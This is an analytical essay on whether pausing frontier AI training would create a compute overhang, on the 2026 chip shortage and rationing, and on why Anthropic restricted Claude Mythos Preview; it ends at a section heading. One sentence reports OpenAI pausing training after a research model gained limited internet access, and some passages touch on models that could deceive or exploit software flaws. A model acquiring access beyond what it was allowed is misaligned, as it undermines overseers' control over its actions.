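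The closest match Heninger found was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely quickly for the next two years. They didn't quite reach the pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again. He notes that few people put much money into the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner.

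Optical cables and particle accelerators come closer to the pattern of a pause followed by a jump, but their pauses had technical causes. One new generation of optical cable, for example, needed three changes to work at the same time, so it came late and brought a large improvement. The United States did ban alcohol, and ended the ban in 1933 after 13 years. Heninger couldn't find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition, but people drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

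He concluded that there are no good examples, and that progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. He also cites nuclear power as a sign that people don't expect this pattern elsewhere. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper to build, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that a return to the 1960s cost trend would bring. He still considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

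Very few of the several hundred graphs in Heninger's search show an outside interruption that later ended completely. Only those few can test the overhang argument, and the best test among them partly supports it. The search is good evidence that pauses followed by catch-up are rare in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a pause does occur and the key input keeps improving.

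In the comments, a reader proposed warships as a better example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' fleets, and the restrictions lapsed in 1936. Aircraft and engines kept improving in the meantime. By the reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier, then built 27 fleet carriers and many escorts. If each escort counts as 30% of a fleet carrier, the force grew more than eightfold in about four years.

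Heninger checked the example by looking up the total tonnage of each navy. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the data was unreliable, in places by as much as a factor of ten. The specialist also pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had more than 30 in 1945, whether or not there had been a treaty.

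The carriers are therefore better evidence of what a country at war can build than of what a treaty had held back. They are still relevant to an AI pause that ends because of a military crisis. Governments might then spend heavily on training, and the jump would be larger than stored-up hardware alone could produce. The naval treaties also show how parties behave under a cap. According to the same reader, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, the United States found better technology within the limits, and Japan eventually left. An AI company under a compute cap would have similar options, beginning with better algorithms.

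### Who keeps buying chips during a pause

Jet engines kept improving through the war because racing cars were a tiny part of the market for them. AI is a major part of the market for chips, so a pause could slow the chip progress that the overhang argument assumes, just as a slump in demand for AI could. Defenders of pausing argue that a pause would also slow the growth of every other input, including investment in data centres, AI research and the number of people entering the field. Some of these inputs depend on others being in place first, so developers couldn't make up all the lost time at once.

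Some reply that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. Rodriguez (2026) emphasises in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people would go on using existing models. Companies would also keep buying chips to run them. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that AI agents are so useful and consume so many tokens that the world needs all the compute now under construction. If he is right, a cap on training could leave most of the overhang in place.

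Only 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's estimate implies that training, research and internal use took about two-thirds. If a pause stopped all of that, Anthropic's users would have to use about three times as much compute to keep the same chips busy. At OpenAI, which split its compute about evenly between serving users and other work in 2025, use would have to double. That might not take long, because customers who can't get enough capacity now would take some of it and lower prices would attract others. But OpenAI's revenue is a reason for caution about how fast use would grow. It stood at an annual rate of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom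 Hitting A Wall?*.

Investors would probably react before customers did. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks AI's current finances might not survive a pause. In his reply to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a critique of his views, he predicts that developers would suffer substantially and that some compute would go to other uses. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, from the investment manager Invesco, is less pessimistic. It describes better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of growing demand for compute. A slowdown would threaten the first, but falling prices should keep adoption growing.

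Existing orders would delay any fall in chip production. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Sees Biggest Fall In 22 Months* reports that Nvidia's supply-related commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. Customers and suppliers can renegotiate, but many of the chips and data centres planned for the next year or two would probably still be built. The stock of hardware would therefore grow almost normally at the start of a pause and more slowly later, unless running existing models had by then replaced training as the main source of demand.

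### A three-year pause in numbers

One critic of pausing estimated that after three years, a training run of the same cost would be 4,096 times larger, or 32,768 times larger with budget growth included. The estimate includes a 64-fold gain in compute per dollar, because the critic took one Nvidia gaming card to be four times as good at inference as the previous one and assumed three more such gains in three years. Nvidia released those two cards two years apart, so even if every generation brought a fourfold gain, compute per dollar would grow only eightfold in three years. Epoch AI measures growth of 49% a year, which gives a 3.3-fold gain in three years (1.49^3). At that rate, a 64-fold gain would take more than ten years.

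The critic then assumed that algorithms would give another 64-fold gain and that training budgets would double every year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the gain over three years would be 27-fold instead. The budget assumption is modest, since the cost of frontier runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. Three years of doubling from the estimated cost of Grok 4 would bring a run to $4 billion, well within OpenAI's compute budget.

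| Added step | Critic's running total | Running total at measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 3.3 |
| Better algorithms | 4,096 | 89 |
| Training budgets doubling yearly | 32,768 | 715 |
| Limit from the stock of chips | not considered | 475 |

The stock of chips caps the total rather than multiplying it, because a bigger budget helps only if there are chips to buy. With 3.3 times the compute per dollar and eight times the budget, a developer could pay for 26 times as much physical compute. But the world's rated capacity has lately been growing 2.6-fold a year, or about 18-fold in three years. If the largest training run kept its present share of that capacity, it could be only 18 times larger. Multiplying that by the gain from algorithms gives about 475 times as much effective compute. A developer could exceed that by diverting chips from serving its customers or by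 outbidding other companies for chips.

Even this number overstates the jump in most versions of a pause, because gains from algorithms and chips accumulate differently. If the rule caps only training compute, developers can use better algorithms in new models that fit under the cap. The 27-fold gain from algorithms then arrives gradually during the pause, and AI keeps improving. Only the 18-fold growth in hardware remains unused until the pause ends. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so a factor of 18 equals about 21 months of growth at that rate.

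If the rule instead forbids any improvement in capability, gains from algorithms could accumulate too, but there would be fewer of them, because researchers would have less reason to look for them and would have to test their ideas on small models. At Patel and Han's small-model rate of 1.57-fold a year, three years would bring a gain of about fourfold rather than 27-fold.

Weaker demand for chips would shrink the overhang further. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the first year, because of existing orders, and then only 1.3-fold in each of the next two, it would end up 4.4 times larger. That equals about 11 months of normal growth in training compute. A three-year cap on training alone would thus store up between one and two years' worth of hardware growth. This overhang would be real but far smaller than 32,768-fold, and a developer would still need months to move the chips, prepare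 the run and complete it.

A pause has a more certain effect on the running overhang. If there are 18 times as many chips when the pause ends, 18 times as many copies of any new system could run from the start, even if developers don't catch up in training.

### How a pause might end

An overhang does no harm while the restriction holds, so Stein-Perlman considers how a restriction might fail. It could expire on a fixed date, or a court could strike it down. The government could lift it, perhaps because another country had taken the lead. Companies could evade it by hiding large training runs or moving abroad.

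Heninger doubts that governments often lift restrictions completely. A temporary ban creates a coalition in favour of keeping it and leaves the industry that opposes it with less money and influence. When a ban ends, other restrictions usually replace it. In 1974, American biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and within about a year strict guidelines had replaced the halt. Those guidelines have since loosened, but the rules remain tighter than they were before 1974.

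Countries compete more strongly over AI than over most regulated technologies. In September 2026, US president Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, and the Chinese response was hostile, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If only the United States paused, the pause would be at risk of ending whenever Chinese laboratories seemed about to catch up.

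Two recent estimates suggest this might not happen quickly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. When American models stop improving, followers have less to copy. Still, a lead of about a year wouldn't guarantee that a three-year pause lasted, especially if politicians believed the gap was closing faster.

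Evasion also gets easier over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, then after three years a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP matches what took 10^26 before. A regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap and monitor far more training runs. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of a run further, so small developers would narrow the leaders' advantage during the pause.

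### Is a sudden jump worse?

Most people who worry about advanced AI agree that a gradual rise in capability is safer than a sudden one of the same size. Stein-Perlman adds that time is most valuable shortly before dangerous models arrive, when researchers can study similar models and politicians can better understand what they face. But a pause also adds time, so a gradual rise without a pause and a sudden rise after one would not cover the same period.

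Suppose a dangerous system is two years of normal progress away. Without a pause, safety researchers have two years, with steadily better models to study. With a three-year pause, followed by a six-month sprint as developers use the hardware accumulated during it, they have three and a half years, but models better than today's for only the last six months. The pause helps if safety research can make good progress with today's models, and does harm if most of the important work needs later ones. This harm is smaller if the sprint takes longer, and disappears if the sprint takes as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause.

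Today's models are far better research subjects than those available when Belrose wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little from them about such risks. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. If he is right, the case for gaining time is much stronger than it was in 2023, though Belrose's concern would still apply to dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

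Leicht cited the small compute overhang of 2026 as one reason to leave a favourable situation alone. *contra leicht on ai pauses* dismisses the point because taking humans out of AI research would speed up progress far more than any overhang could. But the two effects are linked, because a company's chips limit how many automated researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. A pause that let the chip stock grow 18-fold would make automated research more powerful from the day it became legal, unless the rules also limited how much compute it could use.

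### The proposals and pauses of 2026

None of the main 2026 proposals from AI companies is a pause of the kind the overhang argument describes. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". He called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for a law instead.

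Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers could not train or deploy models above a threshold until their safety measures had improved to match. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of that rule and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Some politicians consider this far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed, with Senator Bernie Sanders, a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

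OpenAI has briefly paused some of its training twice. Axios reported in August that the company would suspend some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows about 6% in two weeks and 20% in six, so neither OpenAI's pauses nor Anthropic's delay could build up much of an overhang. Competition also makes long voluntary pauses unlikely because, as Rodriguez points out, rivals can release a better model in any week that a company holds back.

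On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

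Limits that rise in steps directly address the overhang problem. However many chips accumulate, a developer can jump only as far as the next limit, so regulators control the size of the jump by setting the size of the step. This works only if the limited metric measures the capability that matters. If Kaplan is right about perplexity, developers could use their spare chips for reinforcement learning and make models much more capable while staying under the limit. Stein-Perlman had recommended a similar approach for compute, with a ceiling that rises gradually or gives way to safety tests instead of just ending. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticises Anthropic for calling for a slowdown without explaining what would allow development to resume.

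Other proposals would change how companies use their chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests the US government could start with a temporary pause during which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A longer-lasting option would reserve, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes an audited cap on the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year, which they want governments to use to set up something more durable.

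Such a cap keeps the chips in use and companies' revenue growing, but it leaves all the hardware in place. In Larsen and Dean's example of an uncapped company, 64% of compute goes to improving capabilities. Raising the share from 15% back to 64% would increase that compute 4.3-fold, equal to about 11 months of growth at the fivefold annual rate, before counting any new chips. A company could make the switch quickly by turning away customers, though contracts would slow it down. The overhang would be largest if a crisis ended the cap abruptly, and small if regulators raised the cap a few percentage points at a time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers limits on inputs such as compute fairly easy to game and wants to combine them with safety requirements and speed limits.

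Companies could also keep training models but release fewer of them. Elon Musk replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Developers would then keep learning from each training run, so no training overhang would form. The public would still see a jump in capability whenever a company released a model several steps ahead of the previous release.

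A slowdown would also suit the companies commercially. Thompson believes that concern about safety is the real motive, but he argues that slower progress would also ease business problems caused by the rapid improvement of models. He calls these problems overhangs too, though he doesn't mean unused chips. Companies could also spend less on research while existing models kept bringing in revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's November announcement, according to Parekh. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, agrees that a coordinated slowdown could give the laboratories some financial relief but finds no public evidence that costs prompted the calls. A commercial benefit makes a slowdown easier to sustain, which lowers the risk of a sudden end. It would also leave companies with more money for a large training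 run afterwards.

### Capping training or limiting chips

Stein-Perlman observes that the overhang argument doesn't apply to every way of slowing AI. A policy that makes compute more expensive leaves developers with less of it to use later. Limits on chip production would do this most directly. If factories made fewer AI chips for three years, the 18-fold growth in compute would not have built up by the end. Compute could then grow only as fast as companies built new factories and data centres, and no developer could speed that up much by changing its plans.

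Production limits wouldn't remove the chips that already exist, or stop better algorithms from getting more out of them. Limiting chips also affects everyone who uses AI, including hospitals, small businesses and safety researchers, whereas a cap on the largest training runs affects only a few companies. Chips are already in short supply, so the price of renting them would rise further.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres. If it covered the buildings but not the chips, chipmakers could sell chips to data centres in other countries or stockpile them, and some of the overhang would still form. Export controls, which Amodei wants to keep alongside any slowdown, limit the hardware available in China but not how much American companies can accumulate.

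Governments can impose a cap on training much faster than a limit on chip production, and can remove it just as quickly. To avoid a large jump when the cap is lifted, they could also slow the growth of the chip supply, or raise the cap on a published schedule. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the chip stock grows about 27% a quarter. A cap that rose by at least that much each quarter would let developers use new hardware roughly as it arrived, so little would accumulate, but it would do little to slow them. A tighter cap would slow them more but leave more unused hardware to release gradually later.

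## How a shortage of chips delays deployment

A shortage of chips can slow the spread of AI even if no government orders a pause. For much of 2026, AI companies could not serve everyone who wanted to use their models, so their choices that year show what they give up when they run short of chips.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

A developer divides its chips among training, experiments and serving users. New chips take months to arrive, so in the short run, using more chips to serve users leaves fewer to train the next model. Ben Thompson's Stratechery article *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that this opportunity cost is a bigger problem for AI companies than the cost of running the chips. Microsoft, for example, missed investors' expectations for its cloud business, Azure, even though customers wanted more capacity. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said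 that Microsoft supplies its own products first, then its researchers, and leaves the remainder for Azure. She said Azure's growth figure would have been over 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the first two quarters of Microsoft's financial year.

Anthropic also spent about two-thirds of its compute budget on research and other internal use in the first half of 2026, and only 27% on serving paying customers. If a developer with that split moved a tenth of its total compute from research to customers, its serving capacity would rise by 37% and its research compute would fall by 15%. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a 15% cut sets it back by about five weeks.

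Developers can also maintain the compute they use for research and give users less. The table shows which responses delay a capability and which only limit how widely people use it.

| Response | What users lose | Does it delay a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices | Uses worth less than the new price | No, but fewer people can afford it |
| Cap usage | Long or frequent tasks | Usually not |
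| Drop a product | That product | Only if no competitor offers the same |
| Serve a smaller model | Some quality | Yes, until small models catch up |
| Hold a model back | All access to it | Yes, for everyone outside the developer |
| Take chips from research | Nothing at first | Yes, for everyone, including the developer |

A very low usage cap can have the same effect as withholding a model. If an agent needs two days to finish a job and the user's allowance runs out after an hour, the user can't in practice use the agent for that job.

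### Rationing in 2026

Anthropic's customers noticed the shortage first, when outages became frequent in mid-February. Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. That is almost 23 hours of downtime, whereas the 99.99% standard of established cloud providers allows 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because of the outages. In late March, Anthropic changed its session limits and temporarily doubled allowances outside peak hours to spread the load.

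Some users also got worse answers. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman counts at least three times when Anthropic accidentally made its coding agent, Claude Code, less capable while trying to free up capacity. One of these faults lasted more than a month.

Traffic through OpenAI's developer interface rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026. At that rate, it would grow six- to ninefold in a year. OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Sora's app and website were to close on 26 April and its developer interface in September. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was also shelving other projects because it lacked the resources.

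Companies that build coding tools on these models passed the shortage on to their users. GitHub announced new limits for its Copilot assistant on 10 April, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to another model. Windsurf had introduced daily and weekly quotas in March. OpenAI began charging businesses for its coding agent, Codex, by the token instead of by the message. Most of these measures restricted heavy use of existing capabilities, but closing Sora removed video generation from OpenAI's range, though other companies also offered it.

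The most sharply rationed model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. According to The Decoder, it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. At launch, Anthropic planned to include it in subscription plans only until 22 June and then charge everyone by the token. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, blamed a lack of capacity and said the company hoped to restore it to the plans later, according to Fast Company Middle East.

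Anthropic changed course on July 20. Plans costing $100 a month or more now included Fable, but subscribers could spend only half their allowance on it, and the allowance shrank by a third as a bonus period ended. Customers on the $20 plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed similarly at a third of the cost. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back training to serve the extra users.

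By autumn, conditions had eased for customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it cut the price of rereading already processed text by 75% (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October, Anthropic and then OpenAI gave many of their higher-paying subscribers extra credits for building their own software (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for November's version, lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, and the $20 plan includes the model again.

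Most chip rents were still rising in late November, so these price cuts don't show that chips had become plentiful. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to cut prices even if capacity remained tight, and more efficient serving may have helped it afford the cuts. Anthropic was also still adding supply. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

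### Is demand for tokens outgrowing supply?

In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could generate and compared that with demand. They assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6 and each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

Their method compares the time a job needs for arithmetic with the time it needs for moving data. Reading a request mainly takes arithmetic, while writing the answer mainly takes data movement, so a well-run system overlaps the two. The slower of the two then determines how long the work takes. For B users sharing a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with 8,000 tokens read and 1,000 written per request, the time in milliseconds to finish one request for every user is about:

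time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The first term is arithmetic, and the second is data movement, including 869 milliseconds for repeatedly fetching the model's weights. Adding users spreads that fixed time across more people until about 870 share the rack. After that, arithmetic is the limit, and more users only slow the service for each of them.

Emberson and Sevilla then calibrated the model against 111 benchmark runs on real hardware. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowered the estimate for a rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. For all the Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025, the calibrated model gives the totals reported earlier, 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. Blackwell chips provided only about 40% of the world's AI computing speed, so total capacity was higher.

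Demand is harder to measure. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which includes perhaps a million output tokens per person per day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

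Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Google's token volume had been growing about tenfold a year, as had the estimated total for all providers. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.9-fold each year. The table shows how long supply would meet demand, treating the two estimates as if they applied to the same date.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Supply per second | Time until demand exceeds supply, high estimate of demand | Low estimate of demand |
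|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 18 months | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Already exceeded | 10 months |

The range is too wide to predict when a shortage will begin, but it shows that coding agents with long contexts should run short of compute first. Companies' token counts include only the requests they could serve, so the counts understate demand once rationing begins. But a count that mixes large and small models may overstate the growth in demand for large ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes analyses of this kind as informal and opinionated.

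The comparison's most important assumption is that efficiency stays constant, which leaves out better methods that let a small model do the work of a larger one. If those methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the supply of that capability grows about tenfold a year (3.4 × 3), roughly as fast as token volumes have been growing. Compute for the largest models can therefore be scarce even while last year's capabilities are abundant. Emberson and Sevilla expect the largest models to become more expensive and to be used mainly for valuable work such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models that quickly match today's best.

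Better efficiency could also increase demand by making new uses worthwhile. Developers would then still be short of chips, but people would get more work out of AI than before, so the shortage would slow the spread of AI without reversing it.

### The overhang that ran out

Newman attributes the shortage to the end of an earlier overhang of chip factories rather than finished chips. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Chip factories can switch between designs fairly easily, so the industry could move production to AI much faster than it could have built new ones. Large amounts of digital text were available for training, and most office work was already on computers, where AI could take it over.

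By Newman's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 and now doubles every seven months. Doubling at that rate throughout would have multiplied capacity only about 170-fold by May 2026, so growth must have been faster at first. This fits his explanation, because moving existing production to AI brings the largest gains early.

Once AI uses most of a factory's output, little is left to shift to AI from other uses. Newman cites a forecast that AI will take more than half of all memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. At 69%, shifting all the rest to AI would increase its supply by only 45%, which is less than four months of growth at a seven-month doubling time. Further growth then depends on new factories or on getting more computing out of each chip. Newman also mentions the common expectation that AI will use most of the production of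 advanced chips by 2030.

In his account, developers used up the overhang over several years, without a sudden jump. The spare factories could make chips quickly, but someone still had to order them, build data centres and find customers. When AI agents then increased demand, much less spare capacity was left. Chips for a similar surge starting in 2026 would take longer to arrive.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

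Anthropic may have held back Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Fable, for safety reasons, for lack of chips, or both. The public first learned of the model on 26 March 2026, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement in an open data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the draft of unprecedented cybersecurity risks and said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes the phrase "very expensive for us to serve" and reports that Anthropic planned to make the model much more efficient before general release.

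Anthropic gave its official explanation on 7 April in the *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The company attributed the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use the model, and only for cybersecurity. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction.

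The next day, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* reported the memo's figures for computing capacity, in gigawatts of power. All the figures for Anthropic are OpenAI's estimates.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
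|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | | 3–4 |
| 2027 | Low double digits | 7–8 |
| 2030 | About 30 | |

OpenAI supported its point about Mythos by citing Thompson, who had suggested that a lack of compute might have influenced the limited release. Thompson was inferring Anthropic's reasons from outside, and OpenAI had an interest in convincing investors that its rival was short of chips. When Bloomberg asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement about a new supply deal with Google and Broadcom, but that statement did not address the claim about Mythos.

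Anthropic was short of chips. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April, while OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's capacity would take all of 2026 to double or triple. Thompson argued that a wide release, especially to subscribers who don't pay per use, would have made the shortage much worse. He also pointed out that keeping the model private stopped competitors from distilling it.

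A lack of chips doesn't fully explain the terms of the release, though. A company that was only short of compute could have sold the model at a very high price to anyone willing to pay. Anthropic instead excluded customers who wanted Mythos for ordinary programming, where demand was strongest, and promised its cybersecurity partners up to $100 million in free usage, according to Quartz (2026). A desire to block distillation could explain why Anthropic kept the group of users small, but not why it restricted what trusted partners could do.

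Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as the first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biological research. It also cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had therefore reduced both the safety problem and the compute problem in the same two months, so the release date doesn't show which one caused the delay. Gizmodo judged compute at least as important as safety, while Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that AI companies tend to understate their worries and that Anthropic would have gained more attention by releasing Mythos Preview.

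Events after June are more informative. Fable already had its safeguards when Anthropic limited subscribers' access to it, and the company gave capacity as the reason. US export controls caused a separate three-week suspension (Noqta, 2026). In November, Anthropic was still offering Mythos only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without some of the safeguards, and it starts at the same price. Serving a request should take about as many chips with either, so the continuing restriction on Mythos is almost certainly about safety.

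The evidence suggests that safety was a real reason for the restriction in April, and probably the main one. It also shows that Anthropic would have struggled to serve Mythos widely even without that concern. Without records of the company's internal discussions, it is impossible to tell whether plentiful chips would have brought the public version forward by a few weeks.

### More time to adapt, or longer private use

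Holding back Mythos gave software maintainers a head start, but they were slow to use it. By 22 May, they had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, or 6%, according to an Anthropic update that the AI vendor WaveSpeed reported. A two-month delay helps only if people can make the necessary changes in that time. The delay would have helped even less if Anthropic had kept the model secret, because the maintainers wouldn't have known what to fix.

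A delay at one company also lasts only until a competitor catches up. In April, Zvi guessed that OpenAI would need months to match Mythos's abilities, Google a few months more, and open-weight developers one to two years. By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Fable. A shortage that affects every developer could delay wide use for longer, though falling costs would keep shortening that delay.

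Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the official announcement and 15 weeks before the public release of Fable. A company needs far fewer chips to provide a new model to its employees than to millions of customers. In a shortage, it may also decide that the most valuable use of those chips is developing the next model. Newman expects early access to the best coding agents to become an important advantage for the leading companies. If he is right, a strong system that a shortage keeps private can still speed up work on its successor, and the public then has less time between the first system it sees and the next.

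Private use also leaves outsiders with less evidence. Zvi noted that independent researchers couldn't run their usual tests on Mythos Preview. Anthropic reduced this problem by giving access to government bodies and other outside testers and by publishing its first system card for a model without a general commercial release. A developer that held back a model only because it lacked chips might not do the same.

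A chip shortage benefits society most when it delays training, because then no one, including the developer, has the new capability yet. Anthropic's division of compute in early 2026 suggests that developers will resist slowing their training and make users wait instead. Price is also a poor way to decide which users get access. In July, customers on Anthropic's $20 plan lost routine access to Fable, while anyone with enough money could keep paying by the token. Zvi expects attackers to pay for tokens whenever an attack would earn more than it costs, so a high price alone would not keep a dangerous capability away from them.

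## How a shortage of chips concentrates deployment

In a chip shortage, sellers choose among customers who are all willing to pay, and they usually prefer the largest and safest. A developer that can't get enough chips may have to give up on training a competing model, whereas customers who lost access to Fable in July 2026 could switch to a competitor's model.

### How large buyers get ahead

Large developers can reserve chips long before they need them. Anthropic, for example, does so 12 to 18 months ahead. A start-up that has raised enough money for one year can't easily promise to pay for chips the year after. Chip designers compete for supplies in the same way. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments probably reserve memory and packaging as well as processors, which leaves less for smaller designers.

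Long contracts also favour large customers. Companies that build data centres usually borrow much of the money, and lenders want a tenant who will still be paying rent in five years. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese technology company Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns. A lease that long takes chips off the market for most of their useful life.

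A few companies avoid the queue for Nvidia's chips by designing their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which its own TPUs account for almost 4 million. Google still has to compete for memory and factory capacity. Designing a chip pays off only at large scale. If the design costs $500 million, it adds $100 to the cost of each chip when a company makes 5 million, but $10,000 when it makes 50,000.

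OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, some of which are also their shareholders. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. When a cloud company rents chips to a developer it partly owns, it collects the rent and its stake may also gain value. An unrelated start-up can offer only the rent. The contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how much this affects who gets chips. These ties also aren't exclusive. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents chips to both Anthropic and Google.

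### Why the same list price costs a small buyer more

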